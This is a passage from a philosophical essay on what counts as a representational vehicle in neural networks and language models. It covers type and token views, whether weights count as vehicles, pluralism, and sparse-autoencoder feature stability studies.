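| | Embeddings | One later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 2 | 2 |
| Vectors | 2 (identical) | 2 (different) |
| Vehicle tokens | 2 | 2 |
| Vehicle types, if each exact vector is a type | 1 | 2 |
| Vehicle types, if each cluster of senses is a type | 1 | 2 |
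| Vehicle types, if all nouns form one type | 1 | 1 |

On the token view, each vehicle token is a separate vehicle, so there are two at each stage. On the type view, the number depends on how much variation a type can include. The modest version of Shea's proposal treats each exact vector as a type, and the radical version treats each cluster as a type. Shea also allowed clusters to contain smaller clusters, as they did in Elman's network, so the two senses of "bank" could be separate types under a broader type for nouns.

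The token view has its own problem with counting, because the idea of a dated occurrence doesn't determine how long an occurrence lasts. If every layer produces a new vehicle, there are 64 vehicles at the two positions. But a token theorist could also treat everything that happens at one position, from the first layer to the last, as a single occurrence, which gives two vehicles. Shea accepted such extended vehicles in networks with feedback, where he took them to be processes that unfold over time.

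Suppose a second prompt mentions a grassy bank, and the vector for that bank falls in the same cluster as the one for the river bank. The later layer now has three vehicle tokens and three exact vectors, but still two clusters of senses. If someone then runs the first prompt again and the computer produces exactly the same numbers, there are five vehicle tokens, while the number of types stays the same on every version of the type view.

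Exact repetition therefore separates the token view from even the finest type view. It may never happen in a brain because, as Mace points out, the connections between neurons change from moment to moment. A language model can repeat a computation exactly. The second run then contains nothing that needs further explanation, but the token theorist must still say that its vehicles are new.

Mace's work also gives the token theorist a better defence, which is to question whether the types are real. To treat two patterns of brain activity as the same, neuroscientists remove some of the differences between them, for example by smoothing a record of a neuron's firing or averaging over a group of animals. Mace calls this coarse-graining, and warns that it may lump together vehicles that the brain keeps separate or discard details the brain uses. If so, at least some of the types would be products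 of the researchers' methods, though the occurrences would be real.

One occurrence provides very little evidence about what it represents, which is a difficulty for this defence. In a single run of the "bank" prompt, the vector at the sixth position might represent land beside a river, a noun that follows "river", or simply the sixth word. A researcher can distinguish these possibilities only by using other prompts in which these features do not all occur together, and by judging which of the resulting vectors count as the same state. Mace makes the general point in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that evidence for a proposed vehicle requires researchers to re-identify tokens of its type. A token theorist could accept this and say that types are only a means of learning about tokens. That position is consistent, but every explanation the theorist can support still relies heavily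 on types.

### Combining types and tokens

The two arguments for tokens and the replies to them suggest that the type determines which property a state represents, and the token determines which item the state represents as having that property. For example, a certain type of dashboard warning light means that an engine is too hot. When a light of that type comes on in a particular car, it means that the engine in that car is too hot now.

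We can put the proposal more exactly. Let *V* be a vehicle type and *P*(*V*) the property that it represents. Let *e* be one occurrence of *V*, and let *x*(*e*) be the item that the system is dealing with when *e* occurs. Then

*e* is true if and only if *x*(*e*) has *P*(*V*).

If a consonant produces activity in NETtalk's vowel cluster, *P*(*V*) is the property of being a vowel and *x*(*e*) is the consonant, so the occurrence is false.

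This seems to be the best reading of Shea's account. He identifies the basic vehicles with clusters, but he describes networks as tokening them and gives their contents in terms of the currently presented object. On this reading, much of the dispute over whether vehicles are types or tokens resembles the question of how many words are in "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose". That question has one right answer for types and another for tokens, so people need to say which they mean.

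The remaining disagreement is whether an occurrence could have content without belonging to a type. There are good reasons to think it couldn't. Many theories of content begin with information, which Shea explains as a correlation between types. For example, a high firing rate in certain neurons in the visual cortex raises the probability that a horizontal line is in view. A single event, considered only as that event, doesn't correlate with anything. On Shea's account of clusters, *P*(*V*) likewise depends on what the training examples in the cluster have in common. A new occurrence gets its content from earlier ones, through the type they share.

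If having effects on a particular occasion were enough to make an activation vector a vehicle, all the activation vectors in a network with random weights would be vehicles, although the network has learned nothing. Shea holds that such a network has no vehicles yet, because vehicles appear only when training produces clusters. A token theorist who wants the same result needs a further condition, and a condition about training or correlation will reintroduce types.

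The combined view is less complete for language models than for NETtalk, because it is harder to say what *x*(*e*) is. NETtalk deals with one sound at a time. In the "bank" prompt, the obvious candidate for *x*(*e*) is the word at the same position as the vector, so the vector at the sixth position would represent that the word there means land beside a river. But attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at the twelfth position may also carry the information that an *earlier* "bank" meant land beside a river. In that case, the vector's position doesn't determine which word the information is about.

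The model would need some other way to track which item an occurrence is about, perhaps by binding the information to a role, as in the filler-role structure that McCoy and colleagues looked for. The role is itself a repeatable type, so in a language model the type may have to help determine that item as well as the property the occurrence represents.

### Whether weights are vehicles

The embedding for "bank" is one row in a table of numbers that the model learned in training, so it exists before anyone types a prompt. Each use of the word copies that row into the computation. Grindrod compares the stored embedding to a word's standing meaning, and the vectors that later layers produce to the word's meaning on a particular occasion. In BERT, for example, the closest neighbours of the stored embedding for "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk", so it lies between the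 geological and the musical sense. One sense becomes dominant only when the model processes a particular sentence.

The rest of the weights persist in the same way. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it associated the Eiffel Tower with Berlin instead of Paris. The model's answers to new prompts then fit the new location. In one answer, for instance, a person walking to the Eiffel Tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The new prompts produced new activation vectors, but the change to the weights, which explains the pattern in the answers, lasted from one run to the next.

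If a vehicle has to be an occurrence in a single run, weights cannot be vehicles. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) treats what the weights encode as implicit content or learnt "dispositions", which would fit this conclusion. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even when it is dry. In the same way, an idle model would be disposed to produce states about the Eiffel Tower without containing any representation of it. Budding defends the stronger claim that language models can have tacit knowledge. She means that structures inside the model guide its behaviour as a rule would, although nobody can simply read the rule off the weights. Such a structure is closer to a vehicle, because it is part of the mechanism and researchers can look for it and alter it.

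But a token doesn't have to be confined to a single run. A printed word is a token, and it can stay on the page for centuries. If a company copies one file of weights to a thousand machines, there are a thousand tokens of one type, and each lasts until someone deletes or changes it. Weights that persist in this way could be standing vehicles, which would fit Mallory's distinction between stored contents and the contents of passing activations.

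Copying also makes these tokens easier to re-identify than activation vectors. Shea mentions the philosopher Ruth Millikan's explanation that all printed versions of Magna Carta are alike because they descend from the same original. Copies of a weight file are alike for the same reason, so nobody has to decide how similar two sets of numbers must be to count as the same type. Two activation vectors in different sentences have no such common original.

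The causal argument for the token view still applies to weights. If an engineer makes the Eiffel Tower edit on one of the thousand machines, only that machine's answers change. The argument from truth mostly doesn't apply, because the stored content that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris isn't about any particular prompt. It is true in every copy or in none, and we can judge whether it is true without mentioning a run.

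It is still hard to say which part of the weights would be the vehicle for that content. Budding notes that the weights of individual neurons don't generally correspond one to one with rules, because a network distributes what it learns across many weights. Research on memory in the brain faces a similar problem. Mace describes competing proposals that locate memories in connections between neurons or in molecules such as RNA, and finds that researchers have not established where the vehicle begins and ends. People can agree that two machines hold the same weights file without knowing which numbers in it encode the location of the Eiffel Tower.

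## Pluralists and sceptics about vehicles

Pluralists about vehicles think that a single language model contains several kinds of vehicle, or that researchers can divide it into vehicles in several equally good ways. Sceptics doubt that researchers have found real vehicles, or that explaining a system requires finding them. A pluralist need not be a sceptic, since all the vehicles in a long and varied list could be real.

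### Relations between activation vectors

Mallory argues that we should not expect a network to have only one kind of vehicle, because other complex systems of representation have several. A natural language, for example, has words that refer to objects, sentences that are true or false, and devices that mark a sentence as a question or a command. He counts directions in a transformer as vehicles, and also the distances between activation vectors if some operation exploits them.

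Without that last condition, content would be too easy to have. Any two vectors are some distance apart, so a model would represent a relation between any two things it represented. Suppose two rooms each have a mercury thermometer. The difference in height between the mercury columns matches the difference in temperature, but nothing uses that difference until a device subtracts one height from the other and, say, opens a vent. Mallory would say that the columns have an *analogue* structure all along, and that *structural* representation begins when an operation uses the relation between them.

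He also distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations that affect a computation. Doubling the number of neurons in a layer gives its activation vectors many more ways to differ, but it adds no representational format unless later operations respond to the new differences.

An attention head meets Mallory's condition. In "The keys to the cabinet", let *h*₂ be the vector at "keys" and *h*₅ the vector at "cabinet", and let *Q* and *K* be the head's learned weights. The head computes

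score = (*Qh*₅) · (*Kh*₂).

In a model whose heads look only at the current and earlier positions, each head computes 15 such scores for the five words. A recurrent network works differently. If *x*₅ is the embedding for "cabinet" and *s*₄ is the running state after the first four words, the new state is

*s*₅ = *f*(*As*₄ + *Bx*₅),

where *A* and *B* are weights and *f* is a simple function. By this point the network has already merged "keys" with its neighbours in *s*₄, so it never compares the two embeddings. They could be exactly as far apart as they are in the transformer, but on Mallory's account their distance would represent nothing.

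"Distance" is a loose word for what the head computes. The weights *Q* and *K* emphasise some differences between the vectors and suppress others, and another head with other weights may give the same pair a very different score. The relation that a particular head computes is therefore a better candidate for a vehicle. Computing the relation may not be enough, however, because the head can compute it and make almost no use of it. If one position has a score of 5 and the only other position has a score of 0, the second supplies 1 / (1 + *e*⁵), or about 0.7%, of the information.

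A theorist who wants only one kind of vehicle could reply that the vehicle is the score itself, which is one more activation with its own effects, so relations are not an extra kind. But a score of 5 has no definite content apart from the two positions it connects, so the vehicle still seems to involve the relation between them. Whichever side is right, Mallory's pluralism is compatible with realism, because whether a network performs a certain operation is a fact about the network and does not depend on what researchers find useful.

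Mallory used to require a one-to-one match between vehicles and the things they represent. He now agrees with the philosopher Corey Maley, who argued for a weaker condition that lets two vehicles have the same content as long as the mapping preserves the relevant relations. The weaker condition suits language models better, because several different internal states might all represent that a subject is plural.

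### Formats and the operations that define them

A map and a list of directions can represent the same route in different formats, and each format makes some tasks easier than others. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) object to philosophers' usual practice of classifying formats by comparing them with pictures and sentences, which may be a poor guide to what happens inside a brain or a network. They propose that a vehicle's format depends on its computational profile, meaning the constraints that determine which transformations it can undergo.

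They illustrate the use of formats with the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's discussion of baboons. Female baboons track a hierarchy that ranks families and the members within each family. Suppose a family of four overtakes a family of five. If a baboon stored each pair's ranking separately, as if in sentences, she would have to change 4 × 5 = 20 rankings. If she stored the hierarchy as something like a family tree, she could move one branch. Both formats can hold the same facts, but they differ in what a single operation can change.

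Other theories define formats by content. Christopher Peacocke, for example, holds that analogue representations are those that represent magnitudes. This seems to make a digital display reading "21.5 °C" analogue, although its digits change in steps. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani would instead determine the format by what the system can do with the digits.

Their account supports Mallory's contrast between architectures. The same vector could have one format in a transformer, which can compare it with the vectors at other positions, and another in a recurrent network, which can only merge it into the running state. Nobody could then determine a vehicle's format from the vector alone.

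It is less clear which transformations to count. An attention head can be described as multiplying and adding numbers, or as finding the subject of a verb. A realist can count only the operations that the architecture defines, which do not depend on anyone's interpretation. But those operations are so general that nearly every activation vector in every transformer would have the same format, including vectors that later layers use in quite different ways. To distinguish these vectors, the realist has to describe what the trained weights do, and there may be several good descriptions of that.

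### The dispute over a single correct decomposition

Williams and colleagues see little reason to assume that a network has one true set of parts, though interpretability researchers often write as if it did. They call this assumption the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. A neuron's firing is a simple step in one mechanism and the product of another, in which channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so different decompositions may suit different purposes.

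The main evidence in this dispute comes from sparse autoencoders. A larger autoencoder often replaces one direction with several more specific ones, an effect known as feature splitting. In an early example, one direction responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger autoencoder it split into three directions, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

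Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether some size of autoencoder finds units that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 directions, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Adding some of a larger autoencoder's directions to a smaller one improved its reconstruction of the activation vectors, so the smaller one was incomplete. Of the 1,536 directions in one autoencoder, 657, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the autoencoder half its size.

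But the larger autoencoders also had directions that combined several more general ones, so they were not simply more detailed. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It approximated 49,152 directions by combining about four at a time from a set of 2,304, and accounted for 55% of the variation among them. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check such breakdowns, they gave another language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original direction from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

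The realist has a good reply, using an example from the same paper. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. An autoencoder with six directions can learn one for each colour and each shape. An autoencoder with nine directions may instead learn one for every combination, such as "blue square", because training rewards it for using few directions at a time, and a blue square then needs one instead of two. The network still has six features by stipulation. The nine directions result from the reward, so splitting and combining in an autoencoder do not show that the network has no correct decomposition.

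The realist can also accept the base64 case. Shea allowed broad vehicle types to contain finer ones, so a type for base64 could contain types for its letters and digits, and these descriptions are compatible. "Einstein" is harder, because one decomposition treats it as a unit and the other as a combination. Both could still be right, since one later part of the model might respond only to the whole combination, perhaps to continue a sentence about relativity, while another responded to the German part alone. Each decomposition would then describe real causes. That would confirm Williams and colleagues' claim that there is no single correct decomposition, and a realist could agree with it.

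Leask and colleagues leave open whether any canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several sizes of autoencoder and use the one that suits the task.

### Autoencoders that disagree

Researchers choose an autoencoder's size deliberately, but a random seed sets its initial weights, and nobody thinks that one seed is more faithful to the model than another. If a model had a single list of features and autoencoders reliably found it, two seeds should produce the same directions in a different order.

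Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders often learn different features even when they are trained on the same layer of a model with the same text in the same order. They used a small model, Pythia 160M, and gave each autoencoder 32,768 directions. An algorithm then paired every direction in one autoencoder with a direction in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. An autoencoder has one set of vectors for detecting features and another for rebuilding the activation vector. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both sets gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

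Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared in autoencoders with about 131,000 directions trained on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. The threshold for counting features as shared, a similarity of 0.7, was not especially strict, since it allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some had clear descriptions, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

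Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides activation space but does not provide a complete list of the features that the model truly uses. Their evidence supports this as a claim about autoencoders, but it does not show that the model has no such list, because the language model was the same in every run.

### Instability of the tool and indeterminacy in the model

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and measured how often each feature reappeared. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer.

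These proportions depended heavily on the kind of autoencoder. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative amounts to zero, and its training penalises the sum of the rest. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each direction. The table shows some results for the same layer of GPT-2.

| Autoencoder | Directions active at once | Variation accounted for | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in 5% or fewer |
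|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The autoencoders in the last two rows account for the same share of the variation, but the TopK autoencoder has three times as many unstable features. Both rows describe GPT-2, so the share of unstable features cannot directly measure how indeterminate its vehicles are. Stability also does not prove that a tool is right. ReLU autoencoders produce the results most similar to one another, but they reconstruct the activation vectors less well, and tools with the same bias can make the same mistake.

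The unstable features also had less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructions and put the edited reconstructions back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones were rarely active, but removing the stable features still damaged the predictions much more. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters, while stable ones responded more often to phrases and grammatical roles.

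The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space in every run. Two people can use different axes to describe the same location on a flat map. One might give it as 1 kilometre east and then 3 kilometres north, and the other as about 2.8 kilometres north-east and then 1.4 kilometres north-west. Two autoencoders may likewise learn different directions within the same region.

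Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example to see whether this would produce the pattern. They made vectors from 100 known features, 80 of which pointed in unrelated directions while the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This result helps the realist. The researchers had put all 20 features in the plane themselves, and autoencoders still differed in the features they found. A tool can be unstable even when there is a fact about which features exist. In GPT-2, nobody knows in advance which features exist. The model may use particular directions within the region that autoencoders cannot pick out, or no direction there may matter more than any other. In the second case, there would be no fact about which directions are the vehicles, but the region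 as a whole could still be one. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

More training helps only up to a point. With ten billion text tokens, about 8% of the features in their main set-up were still unstable, and that share had levelled off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close match rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. As the samples grew, the autoencoders reconstructed the activation vectors nearly as well as the 500-million-token one long before they found the same features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own units.

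Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such autoencoders will come to agree as data increases if they have the same training objective, their samples become representative, training approaches the best solution, and every best solution contains the same directions. More data does not make the last condition true. If that condition failed, different sets of directions would score equally well on the autoencoder's objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction from few directions. But the language model was trained to predict text, and its later layers might still distinguish between those sets.

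### Mace's problem of re-identification

Mace raises a more general doubt, which she developed for the brain. Scientists usually become confident that something is real when they can find it repeatedly, with different instruments and in different settings. Realists about vehicles rely on this kind of evidence. To have it, they must be able to say when two patterns of activity are the same, and Mace argues that they have no principled way to do so. If a neuron's activity represents something, the vehicle could be each electrical spike, the sequence of spikes or their average rate. Whether the same vehicle has occurred twice depends on which of these we choose.

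Neuroscientists deal with this by coarse-graining the patterns until they match, and Mace adapts Shea's four requirements to describe when this works well. She thinks meeting the requirements justifies the practice, since researchers learn something important when they can cause a behaviour by reactivating a group of neurons. Meeting them does not justify realism, because a description can do so even if the brain does not use the pattern as the researchers describe it.

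She also considers whether realists could do without re-identification. A better instrument would not help, because the only way to check that it detected real vehicles would be to compare its results with vehicles researchers had already identified. Researchers could try to manipulate a vehicle and observe the effects, but interventions in the brain are imprecise, so it is unclear what caused those effects.

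Mace's later essay, *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, divides the problem in two. *Vehicle indefinity* is uncertainty about a vehicle's boundaries, such as which neurons belong to a group. *Vehicle disjunctivism* is uncertainty about which of several candidates is the vehicle, as in competing proposals about where the brain stores a memory. Mace presents both as limits on what we know and recommends pragmatism about vehicles in the brain.

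Disjunctivism is a less serious problem for language models. Mace's argument depends on the fact that nobody can change one part of a brain while holding the rest still. With a language model, researchers can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and change one part while keeping the others at their original values, so they can compare a neuron, a direction and an attention head as candidate vehicles much more directly. The comparison is still imperfect because directions overlap, and changing the activation along one usually changes it along others.

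Indefinity is harder to avoid, because a complete record of an activation vector does not show which of its differences from another vector matter. The autoencoder studies had to settle this by choosing a similarity threshold of 0.7, which is the kind of coarse-graining Mace describes. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable features fell.

The realist's best answer is that some coarse descriptions are correct because the system responds in the same way to the different cases they group together, as a digital computer does to all the voltages that count as 0. Researchers can test a proposed grouping of activation vectors by replacing one member with another and checking whether the later layers respond differently. In a network the response will often differ slightly, and researchers must then decide how much difference is too much, so the test rules out some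 groupings but sometimes leaves more than one.

A control experiment gives the realist some further support. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most of the stable features disappeared across a wide range of thresholds, so the stable features must depend partly on what GPT-2 learned, not only on the procedure. However, automatic descriptions of the random network's features could still be convincing, so a feature that is easy to describe may not correspond to anything the model has learned.

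### Representation as a way of building models

All sides in these disputes assume that it matters which states are representations. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond sets that question aside and asks what the idea of representation does for scientists. He answers that it helps them use the structure of one thing as a model of another.

Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach. They could describe it by its voltages, but they would understand it faster by treating some voltages as 1 and others as 0 and guessing that it adds numbers. Arithmetic then serves as a model of how the machine's parts affect one another. Researchers do something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon. They describe a pin that moves in a slot in terms of the moon's uneven motion. This helps them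 understand the gears whether or not the gears represent the moon in some deeper sense.

Richmond writes about the brain, but the same reasoning fits a language model. English grammar relates the number of the subject to the form of the verb. A researcher who treats an internal state as representing a plural subject is using that rule to model the network. The rule predicts that if she replaces the state with the one for singular subjects, the network will give "is" a higher probability than "are". If it does, the rule correctly describes part of the network's causal structure, and she did not need a theory of what representation is to show this.

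Richmond calls this approach "methodological nominalism". It is compatible with some states having a special property of being representations, and he describes his account as realist. He claims only that we can understand how these explanations work without knowing about that property. He also says that his account would fail as a definition of representation. One person's hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation, is a good model of another person's, but nobody thinks the two represent each other.

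Realists may object that this makes mistakes depend too much on the researcher. For Richmond, calling a state a misrepresentation means that it departs from the causal pattern the researcher wants to explain. But if a model goes into its plural state after a singular subject and writes "are", it seems to have made a mistake whatever anyone is trying to explain. This is a fair objection to a deflationary account of content, but it has less force against a deflationary account of vehicles, since the state occurred and had its effects on either view.

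The realist can reply that Richmond's account still needs vehicles. The grammatical rule is an accurate model only if one internal state regularly occurs with plural subjects, another occurs with singular ones, and each has the right effect on the verb. To check this, researchers must be able to tell when the same state has occurred again. Richmond can accept this and decline to ask whether the states are representations. Mace, who is sympathetic to accounts like his, agrees that she could restate her worries as problems about identifying causal structure without losing much. A researcher who stopped using the word "representation" would still have to decide whether "The keys to the cabinet" and "The dogs near the fence" put a model into the same state.

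## Whether vehicles must be identified independently of their meaning

Vehicle realists hold that vehicles are real states or parts of a system, and that we can say which vehicle is which without mentioning what any of them represents. They would therefore compare the numerical values of a model's states to decide whether "The keys to the cabinet" and "The dogs near the fence" put it into the same state. It would be quicker to count the states as the same if both represent that the subject is plural, but realists think we must identify the states before asking what they represent. Shea describes vehicles as "real material entities, that interact in virtue of their non-semantic properties". He takes this commitment to separate realists about representation from instrumentalists, who treat talk of representations only as a useful way to predict behaviour.

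Someone can be a realist about vehicles without being a realist about content. Egan takes this position in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, so her account depends heavily on identifying vehicles independently of their meaning.

The relevant non-semantic properties may be formal, functional or physical, depending on what the system's mechanisms are sensitive to. For example, a vending machine might respond to a coin's weight and diameter but not its date, so it would treat two coins that differ only in date as the same.

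### Why a vehicle's meaning should not define it

Suppose a researcher says that a language model answers questions about dogs well because it contains a dog vehicle. This explains almost nothing if "dog vehicle" means only "whatever represents dogs". Molière mocked this kind of explanation in a play where a doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The researcher explains more if she can identify the state in some other way, perhaps as a direction at a certain layer, and show that it causes later layers to raise the probability of "bark". She can then make the further claim that the state she has identified represents dogs.

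Identifying vehicles independently of their meaning fits Shea's account of what content adds to an explanation. A complete causal description of a system, from input to output, need not mention content. Citing content explains how the system's internal states connect with things around it, and so why its internal steps succeed at a task in the world. If content also defined the internal states, the causal description would no longer be separate from the explanation of success.

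Identifying vehicles independently of their meaning also allows researchers to ask which method a system uses. One program might calculate that 7 × 8 is 56, while another looks up the answer in a stored table. They give the same output, so only their internal states can distinguish them. Shea gives a real case from research on how people choose between options that give a reward only some of the time. Rival theories can predict the same choices but different internal quantities on each trial. Researchers calculate what those quantities should be and look for brain activity that rises and falls with them. This work has supported one theory, temporal-difference learning. The test would be circular if researchers could identify an internal quantity only by the content that the theory gave it.

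Someone who prefers to define vehicles by content could reply that placeholders are often useful. Early geneticists knew genes only by their effects, such as the colour of a fly's eyes, and still explained a great deal about inheritance. Similarly, "whatever represents dogs" might be a reasonable starting description. This is a good reply, but anyone who gives it concedes the main point. Those early explanations were good partly because the fly's cells contained something that biologists could later describe in other terms. Researchers who use a placeholder for a vehicle likewise assume that the model contains something that fits a non-semantic description, even if nobody has that description yet.

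Another argument for identifying vehicles independently of their meaning is that representations can be mistaken. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A horse in poor light may produce the same internal state that dogs usually produce. If the state represents dogs, this is a mistake. But if we define the dog vehicle as the state that occurs when there is a dog, the horse cannot have produced it, and the mistake becomes impossible. To describe the mistake, we need to be able to say that the same vehicle occurred and that its content was false.

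A careful opponent would define the vehicle as any state with the *content* that there is a dog, rather than by the presence of a dog. Such a state can be false, but the opponent must still explain why the state that the horse produced has that content. The natural answer is that it is the same kind of state as the ones that dogs produce. This answer is circular if content is also what makes them the same kind of state. Something else must link the horse case to the dog cases, and a shared internal property would do that.

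Identifying a vehicle independently of its meaning also helps to predict what happens after an error. Shea notes that an error at one step is likely to affect the later steps that rely on it, but not the others. Suppose a model wrongly enters its plural state after processing "The key to the cabinets". We would expect it to write "are", and perhaps "they" in the next sentence, but not to lose the information that the text is about furniture. This pattern makes sense if one state is wrong and other states take their input from it. We would have no particular reason to expect it if contents were only a convenient summary of the model's behaviour.

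Shea makes a similar point about learning. People usually gain and lose beliefs a few at a time, which is easy to explain if separate internal states carry them. Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights to change where it placed the Eiffel Tower, and their experiment is broadly consistent with Shea's point.

The last argument is that classifying states by content, at least in the sense of what they refer to, wrongly groups together states with different effects. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* uses the example of Lois Lane, who does not know that Clark Kent is Superman. Her concepts of Clark Kent and Superman refer to the same person but have different effects on what she does. If she is in danger, she will hope that Superman is nearby, but it won't occur to her to hope that Clark Kent is. Classifying the concepts by referent cannot explain this difference, but treating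 them as two vehicles with the same referent can.

The same vehicle can also have different contents in different models. In a philosophical thought experiment, a planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Suppose the people there wrote exactly the same texts as we did and trained an identical language model. On many theories of content, their model's state for "water" would refer to their liquid and ours would refer to H₂O. But the two models would contain the same numbers and produce the same answers, so there would be no computational reason to say that they had different vehicles.

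Philosophers can also handle the Lois Lane case by distinguishing contents more finely. Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference from its sense, the way it presents what it refers to. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" would then have the same reference but different senses. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* objects that senses are not something psychology can study scientifically. Even someone who accepts senses would have to explain what in Lois Lane's brain makes her use one sense rather than the other, and the obvious answer is that she has two vehicles.

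These arguments are strong against the view that content alone determines which vehicle is which. But *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* reports that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks it very unlikely that anyone holds that view. It is harder to settle whether content has any role in determining what the vehicles are.

### Why meaning is hard to leave out

Part of the case for using content to identify vehicles comes from Shea himself. In his thesis, he argued that philosophers had relied too much on the digital computer as a model. A computer's engineers fix its vehicles in advance, so a theorist can start with a list of them and ask what each one means. Nobody makes such a list for a neural network or a brain. Shea wrote that his own choice of vehicles, clusters of activation vectors, was "only vindicated in the light of the useful content attributions that it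 allows". He concluded that theories of a network's vehicles and theories of their contents have to develop together.

Shea's procedure for finding clusters shows how closely vehicles and their contents are connected. It uses only examples that the network classifies correctly, and whether a classification is correct depends on what the network's outputs mean. The procedure also depends on which examples the researcher runs through the network. Content matters most directly in the optional check for sharp changes in the next layer's response. The results of this check may suggest merging two clusters or splitting one. Shea advised researchers to consider the resulting contents before deciding, and to prefer divisions that give each cluster a fairly simple content. For example, a merged cluster for vowels would be better than one for "a vowel or the sound of *k*".

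Shea later gave an example in which the choice of vehicles depends on what a device is for. The device has two input screens, each showing some shapes. It counts the shapes on each screen and cuts each shape into as many equal parts as there are shapes on the other screen. It then joins each part from the first screen to a part from the second and displays the results.

Suppose the first screen shows two shapes with areas of 6 and 3, and the second shows three shapes with areas of 2, 4 and 6. The device then works as follows.

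| Stage | Areas of the shapes | Number of shapes | Total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 6, 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Second screen | 2, 4, 6 | 3 | 12 |
| First screen after cutting | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Second screen after cutting | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Output | 3, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 6 | 21 |

The device has multiplied 2 by 3 to get 6, and it has also added 9 and 12 to get 21. A teacher could use it to show children how multiplication works, and a printer could use it to find out how much ink two patterns need. The inside of the device is the same in both places, but only the number of shapes matters in the classroom. If the largest shape on the first screen grew from 6 to 9, it would still be an instance of the same vehicle there. At the printer's, the total would rise from 21 to 24, so the larger shape would be a different vehicle.

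Shea concludes that a system's vehicles depend partly on its surroundings, and he cites others with related views. Oron Shagrir held that outside factors help determine which computation a system performs. Tim Crane argued that internal states cannot be symbols in a computation unless they have meanings. Thomas Bontley thought that the right description of a system's symbols may depend on what the system was designed or evolved to do. Fodor took the more traditional position that only a system's local properties matter.

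Shea limits the role of surroundings by requiring that the vehicle types, whatever they turn out to be, can be specified by internal properties. The device meets this condition in both places, because anyone can count the shapes or measure their areas without knowing what they are for. How the device is used determines which measurement matters, but it does not change the result of either. The same is true of clusters. Shea says in his thesis that the training examples show which regions of activation space are important, but that those regions can then be described without mentioning the examples.

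Shea has stated this limit in two ways, and the later one is better. The earlier version, in his thesis, requires representations with the same content to be physically similar within one thinker. Lois Lane seems to be a counterexample, at least if content is reference, because her concepts of Superman and Clark Kent refer to the same person but may have little in common physically. The 2013 version requires shared internal properties only where an explanation treats two occurrences as the same representation, so it allows one content to have several vehicles.

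Even this version could be too easy to satisfy. A researcher could collect the activation vectors from a thousand plural sentences and define a type as "any vector on this list". This definition is internal because it mentions only numbers, but the researcher chose the vectors solely by what the sentences mean. The version seems to lack a requirement that the vectors share a property to which the rest of the model responds. Shea adds this requirement by demanding that vehicles interact in virtue of their non-semantic properties. The list would also probably not include the vector from a new plural sentence.

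### Finding a vehicle, individuating it and vindicating it

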